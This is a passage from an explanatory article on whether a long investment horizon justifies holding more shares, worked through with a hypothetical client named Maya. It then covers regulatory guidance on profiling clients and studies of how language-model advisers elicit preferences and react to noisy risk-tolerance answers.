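where θ is the proportion in shares. The bracket is a yearly return with a deduction for risk. A longer horizon multiplies the reward and the deduction equally, so the same θ is best for any T. With the numbers above, holding 52 per cent in shares is worth about 1 percentage point a year more to this investor than holding none. Holding 100 per cent is worth only 0.16 points more than holding none, because the deduction for risk cancels nearly all of the extra return. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, and a portfolio within 16 percentage points of the best one costs her less than 0.1 points a year.

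Reasoning backwards also helps. With one year left, the investor chooses 52 per cent. A year earlier, she knows she will choose 52 per cent next time, however rich or poor this year's returns make her, so she has no reason to choose differently this year. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

For this result, Merton assumes that relative risk aversion is constant, so the investor feels the same about a 10 per cent loss whether she has $60,000 or $600,000. He also assumes that returns are independent, so a bad year doesn't help predict the next one. In a companion paper, the economist Paul Samuelson proved a matching theorem for investors who adjust their portfolios at fixed intervals. Neither proof accounts for a salary or a house deposit.

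### Why a small chance of loss is not enough

Suppose Maya puts all $60,000 into shares. Assume that yearly returns are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a mean log return of 5 per cent and volatility of 16 per cent. The table shows what she could have at the end.

| Years invested | Chance of ending below $60,000 | Middle outcome | Worst 1-in-100 outcome | Worst 1-in-1,000 outcome |
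|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | $69,700 | $36,600 | $29,600 |
| 14 | 12% | $120,800 | $30,000 | $19,000 |
| 30 | 4% | $268,900 | $35,000 | $17,900 |

Maya's chance of a loss falls from 29 per cent after three years to 4 per cent after thirty, and people quote this drop in support of time diversification. But the worst 1-in-100 outcome leaves her with about 61 per cent of her money after three years and 58 per cent after thirty, with a low of 50 per cent at about fourteen years. The worst 1-in-1,000 outcome is much worse after thirty years than after three.

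The 4 per cent figure also makes shares look safer than they are, because it counts a zero return over thirty years as a success. These assumptions imply a safe return of about 2.3 per cent a year. Shares have a 38 per cent chance of ending behind a safe account at that rate after three years, and still an 18 per cent chance after thirty.

Samuelson had made the underlying objection before the 1969 papers, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He recalls offering lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would pay them $200 if they won and cost them $100 if they lost. One declined because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. His chance of coming out ahead would have been over 99 per cent. But he could also have lost $10,000, and someone who weighs every outcome by its utility cannot ignore large losses just because they are unlikely.

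Samuelson proved that a person who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce should refuse the whole series. Such a person would decline the last toss, which makes the second-last toss the last, and so on back to the start. Samuelson adds in a footnote that the theorem doesn't cover someone who would accept the single bet once richer, and who might rationally accept a long series. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, examines people who become more willing to risk a given sum as they grow richer, as Merton's investor does. For small bets, these people need more wealth to accept a longer series. In one of Whelan's numerical examples, a person with a γ of 2 needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven, on which they could lose $1,100.

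Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Dividing one stake among many independent bets reduces risk, and an investor does something similar by buying shares in many companies instead of one. But staying in the market for another year puts the whole stake at risk again.

*A Clarifying Note on Long-Horizon Investment and Dollar-Cost Averaging* (Sato, 2026) traces the confusion to two different measures. On the assumptions above, the standard deviation of the average yearly log return shrinks from 9 per cent over three years to 3 per cent over thirty. But the standard deviation of the total log return, which determines how much Maya will have to spend, grows from 28 per cent to 88 per cent.

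Insurance prices also suggest that time does not make shares safe, since longer protection would cost less if it did. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* (2018) notes that long-dated options that protect against falling shares cost more than short-dated ones. Under the standard option-pricing formula with 16 per cent volatility, a guarantee that Maya's shares will do at least as well as a safe account would cost about 11 per cent of her investment for three years and 34 per cent for thirty.

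### Future earnings

For most people of Maya's age, future earnings are a large asset that never appears on an account statement. Economists call the present value of those earnings human capital. If the earnings are safe, they work like bonds, so an investor who wants 52 per cent of her total wealth in shares must put more than 52 per cent of her savings there. To find the percentage of her savings to put in shares, she multiplies 52 per cent by her total wealth and divides by her savings, up to a maximum of 100 per cent if she won't borrow to invest.

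Counting Maya's entire salary would take her to the ceiling under almost any assumption. A more cautious count includes only what she will add to this goal, assuming the rest goes on living costs. Suppose she can save $3,000 a year. In version B, thirty years of these savings are worth about $64,500 today if they are certain and she discounts them at the safe rate of 2.3 per cent. Her total wealth is then $124,500, or 2.08 times her $60,000. The formula gives 108 per cent, so she would put everything into shares.

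That answer depends heavily on Maya's earnings being safe, and she could lose her job or fall ill. Huggett and Kaplan (2012), in *The Money Value of a Man*, used data on American men's earnings and found that human capital is worth far less than discounting at the safe rate implies. Choi and colleagues keep the same formula but raise the discount rate to allow for this risk. In their worked example, a 55-year-old graduate discounts future pay at nearly 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, Maya's future savings are worth $28,300 and her proportion in shares falls to 77 per cent. At 6 per cent, the proportion is 88 per cent.

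A client's job also affects how much they should hold in shares. According to *Strategic Asset Allocation* (Campbell, 2000), risky pay weakens the case for shares without reversing it, provided that the pay does not rise and fall with the stock market. Investment bankers and executives with large share options, whose pay does move with the market, should lean towards safe assets. For the average American household, Choi and colleagues cite an estimated correlation of only 0.007 between pay growth and share returns.

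Maya can also respond to losses. *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model* (Zvi Bodie, Robert Merton and William Samuelson, 1992) shows that people who can work more or retire later if their investments do badly can take more risk at the start. Young people have more of this flexibility, and in version B Maya has thirty years to use it. In version A she has three years of saving, worth about $8,600, and perhaps some overtime.

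This argument also explains why a portfolio should become more cautious over time. Suppose that after twenty years Maya in version B has $200,000 and ten more years of saving ahead. Her future savings are worth about $26,500 at the safe rate, so her total wealth is only 1.13 times her financial wealth and the formula puts 59 per cent in shares. The proportion fell because most of her future savings have become actual savings. A 54-year-old with the same salary and very little saved should hold proportionally more in shares, but a rule based on age alone would not account for this.

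Choi and colleagues also estimate how much investors lose by following simple rules instead of holding the best possible portfolio. They averaged over 5,103 combinations of pay, returns and risk aversion, with γ between 4 and 10. Holding a percentage in shares equal to 100 minus your age is as bad as losing 2 per cent of lifetime consumption. The equivalent loss is 3.75 per cent for holding 60 per cent in shares for life, 7.86 per cent for never owning shares, and 11.85 per cent for holding only shares. So the crude age rule does tolerably well, even though the usual defence of it is wrong.

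### Mean reversion in returns

Merton's second assumption may also fail. Share returns may show mean reversion, meaning that poor returns tend to precede better ones. If so, later gains tend to offset part of the earlier losses, and the risk of shares grows more slowly over time.

Campbell reviews Jeremy Siegel's figures for American returns after inflation from 1802 to 1997. Over single years, returns on shares ranged from −39 to 67 per cent, a spread of 106 percentage points, compared with 40 for Treasury bills. Over thirty-year periods, the spread of average yearly returns was 8 points for shares and 9 for bills. Averages vary less over longer periods, but if expected returns had been constant, the two spreads would have shrunk at the same rate. The spread for shares shrank faster, which suggests mean reversion. The evidence is limited because the record contains only six thirty-year periods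 that don't overlap.

If returns do revert to the mean, a long-term investor has a reason to own more shares. *Explicit solution to dynamic portfolio choice problem* (2015) models this case and divides the best holding into a basic part that stays the same at every horizon and an extra part that grows with the horizon. But the size of the extra part depends on recent returns. Campbell and Luis Viceira calculated that conservative long-term investors should hold more shares than short-term investors on average, but might need the same number or fewer after a strong run. Someone who expects past high returns to continue cannot also count on mean reversion to make shares safe.

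Mean reversion therefore gives Maya a moderate reason to hold more shares in version B, unless prices are already high. It matters very little in version A, where she may have to sell before any recovery.

### A fixed bill on a fixed date

The house deposit is the strongest reason to treat version A differently. Merton's investor minds a given percentage loss equally at any level of wealth, but Maya needs a particular sum by a set date and may be unable to buy the house if she falls short. Merton notes that his result depends on what the investor wants from her final wealth, and that with other kinds of goals "systematic effects of age will appear".

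Suppose the deposit is exactly $60,000. At 2.3 per cent a year, Maya needs to set aside about $56,000 today to be sure of having it in three years, which leaves roughly $4,000 she can afford to risk. Investing the 52 per cent of that $4,000 in shares puts about $2,100, or 3 per cent of her money, in the market. If she also counts the $8,600 she expects to save over the three years, the figure rises to 11 per cent.

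Under a less strict test, she could hold up to 15 per cent in shares and still reach $60,000 in the worst 1-in-100 outcome, with interest on the rest making up the loss. With 52 per cent in shares, the same outcome would leave her about $10,000 short. On average, the larger holding earns about $1,250 a year more than a safe account, and the 15 per cent holding earns $360 more.

If the same $60,000 bill fell due in thirty years, Maya would need only about $30,300 today to be sure of paying it. She could risk the other $29,700, and under the formula she would put 26 per cent of her money into shares. So the horizon does matter for a fixed bill, because interest on safe investments has longer to accumulate.

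In version B, Maya has no single bill of this kind. She will spend her savings over many years of retirement and can change how much she spends or when she stops work. She needs protection from inflation, which cash provides poorly because, as Campbell explains, money in short-term deposits must be reinvested at interest rates that nobody can predict. An inflation-linked government bond that matures when she needs the money is safer for her, although its price will move in the meantime. In version A, Maya would have to sell such a bond after three years, so those price movements are a real risk.

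### The cost of selling early

Some investments pay more because they are expensive to get out of. A five-year savings bond, for example, might pay half a percentage point a year more than an easy-access account but charge 3 per cent for early withdrawal. In version A, Maya would earn about $900 in extra interest over three years, then pay about $1,800 to withdraw her deposit. In version B, she can hold the bond for the full five years and avoid the charge.

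This argument applies to property funds, private investment funds and fixed-term deposits. It is weak for ordinary listed shares, which Maya can sell within a day at little cost, though possibly at a bad price. A long horizon therefore widens her choice of investments more than it raises the proportion she should hold in shares. Even in version B, she should keep some money readily available for emergencies.

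### A suitable range for each Maya

These calculations give a rough suitable range for each version. Both ranges assume a γ of 3, shares with 16 per cent volatility that return 4 percentage points more than a safe asset yielding 2.3 per cent, and $3,000 a year of new savings. They also assume that Maya has an emergency fund and no expensive debt.

| | Version A: deposit in three years | Version B: retirement in thirty years |
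|---|---|---|
| Future savings | Worth $8,600, so they can cover only a small loss | Worth $28,300 to $64,500, depending on how safe they are |
| Mean reversion | Too little time to rely on it | Favours somewhat more in shares, unless prices are high |
| Fixed bill | $60,000 on a known date | None, and she can retire later |
| Selling early | Avoid anything with a lock-in beyond three years | Acceptable for part of the money |
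| Suitable range in shares | 0 to 15 per cent | 50 to 90 per cent |
| The rest | Insured savings or government bonds that mature by the deposit date | Mostly bonds, including inflation-linked ones |

For version A, the top of the range comes from the 1-in-100 test, and it would rise if Maya could delay the purchase or had other savings. For version B, the bottom is Merton's 52 per cent, rounded, which leaves out her future savings. The top is close to the 88 per cent that results from discounting those savings at 6 per cent. The formula reaches 100 per cent if her earnings are completely safe, but few jobs are, and an all-share portfolio fits poorly with moderate risk tolerance.

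The inputs are uncertain, particularly the extra return on shares. If that return is 3 points instead of 4, Merton's figure drops to 39 per cent, and allowing for future savings at a 10 per cent discount rate raises it to 57. An adviser with different assumptions could justify moving either end of either range by about 10 points. The two ranges would still not overlap, so no single portfolio suits both versions of Maya.

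### Myopic loss aversion

So far Maya's attitude to risk has been a fixed number, but people's choices also depend on how they see the returns. Loss aversion means feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler use the term "myopic loss aversion" for the combination of loss aversion and a habit of judging investments over short periods.

Samuelson's bet, a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, shows how looking at results less often can make a person more willing to take a risk. Suppose he feels each dollar lost two and a half times as strongly as a dollar gained. A single toss is worth half of $200 minus half of $250, or −$25, so he refuses. If he looks only at the combined result of two tosses, he has a one-in-four chance of winning $400, a one-in-two chance of winning $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. That is worth $25 to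 him, so he accepts. If he loses the first toss, he still has an even chance of finishing ahead after the second, and he doesn't feel the first loss because he looks only at the total.

An investor who checks once a year is in a similar position. On the assumptions behind the shortfall table, shares lose money in 38 per cent of years, so Maya in version B would see a loss in about eleven of her thirty yearly statements. If she looked only at the end of the thirty years, she would have a 4 per cent chance of seeing a loss.

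Wesslen, Karduni and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle*, tested this by repeating an experiment that Benartzi and Thaler published in 1999. They recruited people online who already owned investments, and analysed the answers of 198. Each participant divided a hypothetical retirement fund between two unnamed investments, whose returns came from American shares and ten-year government bonds. The investment period was always thirty years, and participants had to answer a question confirming that they understood this. The chart varied, showing simulated returns over 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 years. Participants earned a small bonus based on how their choice performed in a thirty-year simulation.

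Participants put significantly less into shares after seeing one-year returns than after seeing thirty-year returns. With the one-year charts, the average allocation to shares was roughly 40 to 60 per cent. It rose with the length of the period and levelled off at about fifteen years. In a second round, the gap between the one-year and thirty-year views was about 20 percentage points for most of the eight formats tested. A smooth probability curve almost removed the gap, with participants choosing about 60 per cent in shares whichever period they saw.

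The experiment shows that presentation changes choices, since the horizon and the two investments stayed the same. It is less clear which choice was better. Wesslen and colleagues treat 100 per cent in shares as the best answer because it has the highest expected return, but Merton's formula puts much less of a moderately cautious investor's money in shares. The long-run charts also showed average yearly returns, whose spread shrinks over longer horizons. In the shortfall example, the worst 1-in-100 outcome over thirty years is an average return of −1.8 per cent a year. That would be a very short bar on a chart, but it leaves Maya with $35,000 of her $60,000.

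Showing a long-term investor yearly returns can therefore scare her away from shares that suit her, but long-run averages can hide how much she might lose. To learn Maya's real risk tolerance in version B, an adviser should show her the possible final sums in dollars and the falls in value she is likely to see along the way.

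## How an assistant learns a client's horizon and risk tolerance

An adviser can't use any of these calculations until the client has said when she needs the money and how much risk she is willing to take. An assistant has to learn both from a conversation, in which the client may leave things out, contradict herself, or give an answer she would not repeat six months later.

US and European regulators have published guidance on how firms should question clients. FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (2016) describes good practice for brokers but creates no new legal requirements. The SEC's staff issued guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) carry more weight, because national regulators and firms must make every effort to comply with them. The drafters mostly had online questionnaires in mind,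 but ESMA expects firms to assess clients' information consistently however they collect it. According to JD Supra, FINRA wrote that the same principles of customer profiling apply to a professional and an algorithm.

### Which facts the adviser needs

Many robo-advisers base their recommendations mainly or solely on a questionnaire about age, income, goals, investment horizon and risk tolerance, according to *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (Anderson, Burns and colleagues, 2017). The SEC's staff want these firms to consider whether the answers are enough to support both the first portfolio and any later advice. *Digital Advice Platforms* (Wink, 2019) explains that FINRA uses "risk tolerance" broadly, to cover both risk capacity and "risk willingness", and expects firms to establish both. Maya's risk tolerance is moderate in the narrower sense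 of risk willingness, meaning her appetite for risk.

ESMA's examples cover more of the client's life, including marital status, children, job security and any future commitment that will need cash, such as a property purchase. Age is on the list mainly because it helps a firm assess the client's objectives and holding period. FINRA's *Investor Alert* on automated tools warns investors that a tool may estimate their horizon from age alone and miss that they need their money back in a few years for a new home, which is Maya's situation in version A.

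ESMA also tells firms not to rely on clients to rate themselves. A firm should ask what loss a client would accept over a given period rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk, and it should ask about her income and debts rather than whether she has enough money to invest. It should avoid combining several matters in one question, and it should not let the layout of a form steer the answer. An assistant can steer the answer just as easily in conversation by asking Maya, "You're young, so you can afford some risk, can't you?"

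### When a fact is missing

ESMA, like the FCA, does not let a firm advise without the necessary information. It says questionnaires should generally not let clients skip questions, particularly about their finances. For illiquid investments, the necessary information always includes how long the client is prepared to hold them.

Unlike a form, a conversation has no compulsory fields, so the developer has to build an equivalent. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) gave their assistant a list of preferences to collect. The assistant checked the list after each reply and kept asking until it judged that the client had covered everything. A language model then wrote the client's profile, under instructions to record that no information was available wherever the client had said nothing relevant. Without that instruction,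 a model could fill the gap with a plausible guess that later readers couldn't distinguish from the client's own answer.

The client may also give a false answer. Massachusetts's securities regulator complained in 2016 that robo-advisers typically do not verify what clients tell them, and may not know whether the user is a child or a person with diminished capacity. ESMA requires firms to take reasonable steps to check that client information is reliable, and does not let them disclaim that duty in a client agreement. An assistant with access to Maya's linked accounts can check her balance and debts, but not when she hopes to buy a house or how much loss she would tolerate.

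### When answers conflict

SEC staff suggest handling inconsistent answers by either alerting the client on the spot or flagging the answers for the firm to review. Wink reports that their examples include an investor who claims a low risk tolerance and then picks high-yield bonds, and an elderly client who chooses a long horizon. Such answers are not necessarily mistakes, since the elderly client, for example, may be investing for her grandchildren.

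FINRA ranked three ways it found firms handling contradictory answers from clients. Averaging the answers is poor practice because it can put clients in a portfolio that exceeds their risk tolerance. Using the more cautious answer is better, though the portfolio may then carry less risk than the client wants. The best approach is to point out the contradiction and ask further questions.

An assistant can easily ask a client questions, but it may have more trouble noticing when the answers conflict. On a form, two conflicting answers are a few lines apart, but in a conversation Maya may say that she is investing "for the long term" and mention the house twenty messages later. ESMA expects firms to consider the information as a whole, so it isn't enough for the assistant to check each reply as it arrives.

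### When one client has several goals

Maya's two remarks might both be true. Suppose she wants $35,000 for a deposit in three years and the other $25,000 for retirement in thirty. An assistant that can record only one horizon might use the dollar-weighted average of about fourteen years, which matches neither goal. If it recorded only the retirement goal, the range worked out earlier for version B would put $30,000 to $54,000 of her $60,000 in shares. Applying each goal's range only to the money for that goal gives $12,500 to $27,750 in shares, most of it in the retirement money.

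The assistant has to ask the client how much money is for each goal, when she needs it, and which dates could be postponed. ESMA similarly says that firms are likely to need more detail about a client's finances if she has several objectives or long-term ones.

If Maya is buying with a partner and they cannot agree on their objectives, ESMA tells the firm to follow the more conservative objectives or decline to advise. Averaging the couple's knowledge and experience into a single profile would probably not meet the firm's duty to act in their best interests.

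### How well a chatbot draws out preferences

Takayanagi and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this questioning. They recruited participants at a university, and each played an investor described in a story of 150 to 200 words. The story implied three preferences, such as a liking for regular dividends. Llama 3.1 8B questioned the participants in 120 sessions, and the researchers counted how many of the three preferences it captured.

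The model captured 70 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for a human expert given the same instructions and 50 per cent for guessing. It matched the expert at 78 per cent for the growth investor and came close for the cautious income seeker (82 against 89). For the risk-taking investor, it captured only 53 per cent, against the expert's 89. Some of these failures began when participants confused growth shares with value shares, or cyclical companies with stable ones. When participants contradicted themselves or sounded unsure, the model sometimes recorded preferences they had not expressed.

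In the second half of the study, participants discussed four companies with the assistant and then ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and −1 is the reverse order. The average score was 0.11 without a profile and 0.31 with one. When the assistant had a profile, the average was 0.48 if the model had captured more than half of the participant's preferences and −0.23 if it had not, so an inaccurate profile led to worse rankings than no profile.

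Participants rated the assistants with and without a profile about equally, except on the information provided. Another group compared assistants with two different personalities. They said they were more willing to use the extroverted one, although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to it (0.12) than after talking to the other (0.26).

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that current assistants far surpass, and the expert's score comes from only nine conversations. The preferences concerned industries and styles of share, so the study does not measure how well a model finds out when someone needs their money. The finding that participants were confused is less likely to become outdated, because some users of better models will still not know what a cyclical share is.

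### The same person, asked twice

Even a perfect record of a client's answers may be a poor guide to her attitude to risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used two public datasets in which people answered the same risk question twice.

The larger study, the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. It asked them to choose one of four statements about how much financial risk they were willing to take, ranging from substantial risk for substantial returns to no risk at all. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41 per cent chose a different statement in 2009, and 7.5 per cent moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that people kept the same order from most cautious to boldest, and 0 would mean that the first answer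 did not help predict the second.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. But the average answer hardly changed, and a smaller study in Basel and Berlin found similar instability over six months with no crisis. In that study, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risk from 0 to 10. The correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.57, and 36 per cent changed their rating by two points or more.

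Both questions ask people to rate their own willingness, the kind of self-assessment that ESMA tells firms to avoid. A question about a specific loss might produce steadier answers, but Bakshi and colleagues did not test one.

### What a changed answer does to the advice

In October 2026 they gave these repeated answers to seven current models. They drew 800 households from the American survey and described each as a new client, with the age, education, income, net worth and financial assets recorded in 2007. Each household appeared in two versions that differed only in the risk answer, one using its 2007 answer and the other its 2009 answer. The model had to reply with a single number, the percentage of the client's financial assets to hold in shares.

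The profile did not include what the money was for or when the client would need it. The model could only return a number, so the audit does not test whether it would have asked for this information.

The table shows how many percentage points the recommended share holding moved. The last column comes from the first 200 households, whose prompts the researchers sent twice, unchanged.

| Model | Average swing, all households | Swing where the answer had changed | Same prompt sent twice |
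|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column includes the many households that gave the same answer both times. Advice moved by 20 points or more for 23 to 35 per cent of all households, depending on the model. Random variation in the models' replies explains little of this, as the last column shows. The ratings from Basel and Berlin produced swings of 11 to 18 points, so the result does not depend on the crisis. Three rewordings of the prompt changed the swing by 2.5 points at most.

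Moving one level on the four-statement scale changed the recommended share allocation by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points. On Maya's $60,000, that is $11,700 to $17,100 moved in or out of shares because she ticked the neighbouring statement. A shift of that size could fit within the suitable range for version B, which is 40 points wide, but it is larger than the range for version A. No client in this audit had a stated deposit date, so it can't be used to estimate how much one would reduce the shift.

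The researchers also tested 100 households at all eleven ratings on the 0 to 10 risk scale. The models recommended holding 48 to 72 percentage points more in shares at a rating of 10 than at 0, and two of them recommended no shares for any client who answered 0. The actual holdings of American households imply a range of only 26 to 37 per cent in shares across the whole scale. The researchers accept that these holdings are a weak standard, because people often leave their investments alone for years whatever they think about risk.

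### How much the advice should move

The recommendation should change somewhat with Maya's answer. Under Merton's formula, with the assumptions used for her, raising her risk aversion from 3 to 4 lowers her best proportion in shares from 52 to 39 per cent. But her answer only partly reflects her risk aversion.

Bakshi and colleagues estimate the proper response with classical test theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams. It treats an answer as the person's true attitude plus noise. An adviser who knows this should start from the attitude that the client's other facts predict, then move only part of the way towards her answer. That part is

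λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where ρ is the reliability of the answer, meaning the proportion of its variation that reflects real attitudes, and R² is the proportion that the other facts predict. In the American survey ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, which makes λ 0.33. Number the four statements from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and suppose that people in Maya's circumstances typically choose 2. If she chooses 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33.

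To turn that into a portfolio, the researchers needed each model's rule for how attitude should affect advice. They sent the first 200 households again with an added line saying that answers to the question are very reliable, and took each model's response as its rule. Without the line, five models relied on the answer 96 to 100 per cent as strongly as they did with it, compared with 89 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Had the models discounted the answer properly, the figure would have been 33 per cent. The observed swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the discounted rule would produce.

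That ratio is less independent evidence than it looks. For a model that does not discount at all, it comes out near 1/λ, or about 3, whatever the model recommends. It also depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's other facts.
- Advice rises in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
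- The retest correlation measures the answer's reliability.
- A model's response when told that answers are very reliable is its real view of how attitude should affect advice.

The fourth assumption is doubtful because the period included a crash, and any real change of attitude makes the answer look less reliable than it was. With a reliability of 0.57, as in Basel and Berlin, the swings are 1.8 to 2.4 times too large. With a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than in any retest of a single question that the researchers know of, the swings are still 1.3 to 1.5 times too large for six models and about right for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nobody can check the fifth assumption directly. The ratios are too high if a model ignored the added line and kept discounting in its own way, and too low if it treated the line as a request to give the answer more weight.

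This supports only the claim that most of these models treat one answer as nearly certain. It does not establish the right portfolio for anyone, and it does not affect the measured swings.

### Why clients under 40 see the largest swings

Averaged over the seven models, the recommended allocation to shares swung by 20.4 percentage points for clients under 40, 13.6 for those aged 40 to 59, and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, 53 per cent of them against 34 per cent of the oldest group. Each point on the 0 to 10 scale also moved the allocation more for the under-40s, by 8.4 percentage points against 5.2 for the oldest group, because the models cap what older clients hold in shares. At a rating of 10, the models recommended 85 per cent in shares for the youngest group and 55 per cent for the oldest.

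Poorer households also saw larger swings, but they tend to be younger, and most of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, income and education.

Future earnings give many young people a reason to hold more in shares, so a higher ceiling on their shareholdings is defensible. But a higher ceiling also leaves more room for one noisy answer to decide the outcome. Maya is young in both versions, but in version A her answers should not have that extra room.

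### Three ways to steady the advice

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. When the researchers told the models that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later, the average swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but by only 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models discounted the answer, but they also gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. The allocation to shares fell by 6 to 8 points for clients at the two boldest levels. It rose from 4 per cent to 22 per cent for clients who had refused all financial risk, which is the result FINRA feared from averaging.

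Extra questions did little better. For the Basel and Berlin participants, the researchers added answers about how likely each person was to invest in a growth fund, a conservative share and government bonds. Swings fell for most models, but so did differences in advice between clients, and average holdings of shares dropped by 6 to 12 points. These questions concern particular products and do not measure the same attitude repeatedly. By a standard formula, three equivalent questions with a reliability of 0.47 each would have a combined reliability of 0.73, but the researchers did not test such a set.

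The third remedy was to ask the client. The researchers gave each of 200 households a previous answer and wrote three scripts. In the first, the client repeats that answer. In the second, she picks the statement one level away from it, but when the adviser asks about the change, she says that she misunderstood and the old answer still holds. In the third, she picks the same statement as in the second but says that she has deliberately changed her mind. A good adviser should use the new answer only in the third script.

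| Average movement in recommended shares, in points | Advice at once | With the note about noise | After the clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client picked the wrong statement | 33.5 | 17.8 | 1.9 |
| The client really changed her mind | 33.2 | 17.5 | 36.8 |

The note, which told the model only that answers are noisy, halved both the unwanted swing and the response to a real change, because the model could not tell a mistaken answer from a deliberate one. The question almost eliminated the unwanted swing and kept the whole response to a real change in all seven models. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the benefit comes from the information rather than the back-and-forth.

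This test is close to the best possible case, because the scripted clients answered clearly and the researchers supplied the question. It does not show that an assistant would think to ask the question itself. The question offered three explanations (a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty), but no scripted client chose uncertainty, which many real clients might. The method also needs an earlier answer for comparison, so with a new client the assistant would have to look for a conflict among her other answers or ask about risk in more than one way.

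### When a correction overrides the client

For a client with $60,000 who says she will take no financial risk, raising her share allocation from 4 to 22 per cent increases her holding from $2,400 to $13,200. The model's change corrects an error if she ticked the wrong box, but goes against her wishes if she meant her answer. Bakshi and colleagues point out that one answer is not enough to tell which is the case, and that it is up to the client to state her willingness to take risk, while her age, income and wealth affect her capacity to take it.

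That distinction makes some corrections much easier to defend than others. An adviser who keeps version A's deposit out of shares, however bold Maya says she is, is applying a separate test that the rules require. No such test supports raising a cautious client's holding because people of her age usually accept more risk. British firms must recommend in accordance with the client's risk tolerance, and what she said is better evidence of that than a guess based on her age.

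A cautious answer may rest on a misunderstanding. Maya in version B might refuse shares because she thinks a fund can easily fall to zero. ESMA expects firms to make sure that clients understand how risk relates to return and how the time horizon affects this, so the adviser can show her the range of final sums and ask again. If she still refuses, the adviser should respect her decision and tell her that her savings may fall short of what she wants for retirement.

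Asking again can pressure a client, particularly when the firm earns more from riskier products. ESMA warns firms against leading clients to change their profiles to make an unsuitable product appear to fit, and suggests checking for profiles that changed just before a recommended investment. An assistant that rephrased the question until Maya gave a bolder answer would create that pattern. ESMA also requires the firm to tell a client when new information has made her profile riskier or more cautious, which gives her a chance to object.

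## How language models turn a client profile into a portfolio

A developer can look up how a robo-adviser weighs each fact about a client in its scoring rules. Nobody can read a language model's weighting this way, so researchers give a model many client profiles that differ in known ways and see which differences change the recommended portfolio. They agree that stated risk tolerance matters most, but their results for time horizon differ. It had little effect in the oldest model in one study and nearly as much effect as risk tolerance in a study of newer models.

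### Measuring the weight of each fact

Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, the more recent GPT-5.4, and its smaller versions Mini and Nano) to build a portfolio for each. OpenAI has since released newer models than all four. Each profile gave facts such as age, income, savings, debt and dependants, and one of four levels of risk tolerance. It gave the client's investment timeline as 1 to 5 years, 5 to 15, 15 to 30, or more than 30. Each model chose from 20 products, including savings accounts, Treasury bonds, index funds and cryptocurrency, and explained its choice.

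The researchers then trained a surrogate model, a simpler program that predicts the language model's allocations from the client's facts. For each class of product they used either a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or ridge regression, which adds up a weighted score, whichever predicted better. The surrogate gives each fact a weight according to how much it contributes to the prediction, and the weights add up to 1. Ross and Lo measure how far the advice depends on a few facts with a figure they call feature concentration:

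FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s₁ is the weight of the first fact, and k is the number of facts. If four facts have equal weights of 0.25, FC is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25. If one has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, FC is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If one fact has all the weight, FC is 1.

For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, FC was 0.78. Risk tolerance had a weight of 88.2 per cent, which alone accounts for 0.778 of that figure. The surrogate explained about 88 per cent of the variation in these allocations, so it approximated the model well. Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should draw on many facts depends on one or two. The table shows the weight of risk tolerance in each model's allocation to shares.

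| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

### How much the timeline counted

Ross and Lo publish a weight only for the most heavily weighted fact in each product class, which is never the timeline. They describe age and timeline as secondary factors that risk tolerance heavily outweighs, except in GPT-5.4, which spreads the weight more widely. The remaining weight sets an upper limit on the timeline's share. GPT-4o had only 11.8 per cent left for the timeline and every other fact combined. GPT-5.4 had 44.7 per cent left, so its timeline could have had a large weight or almost none.

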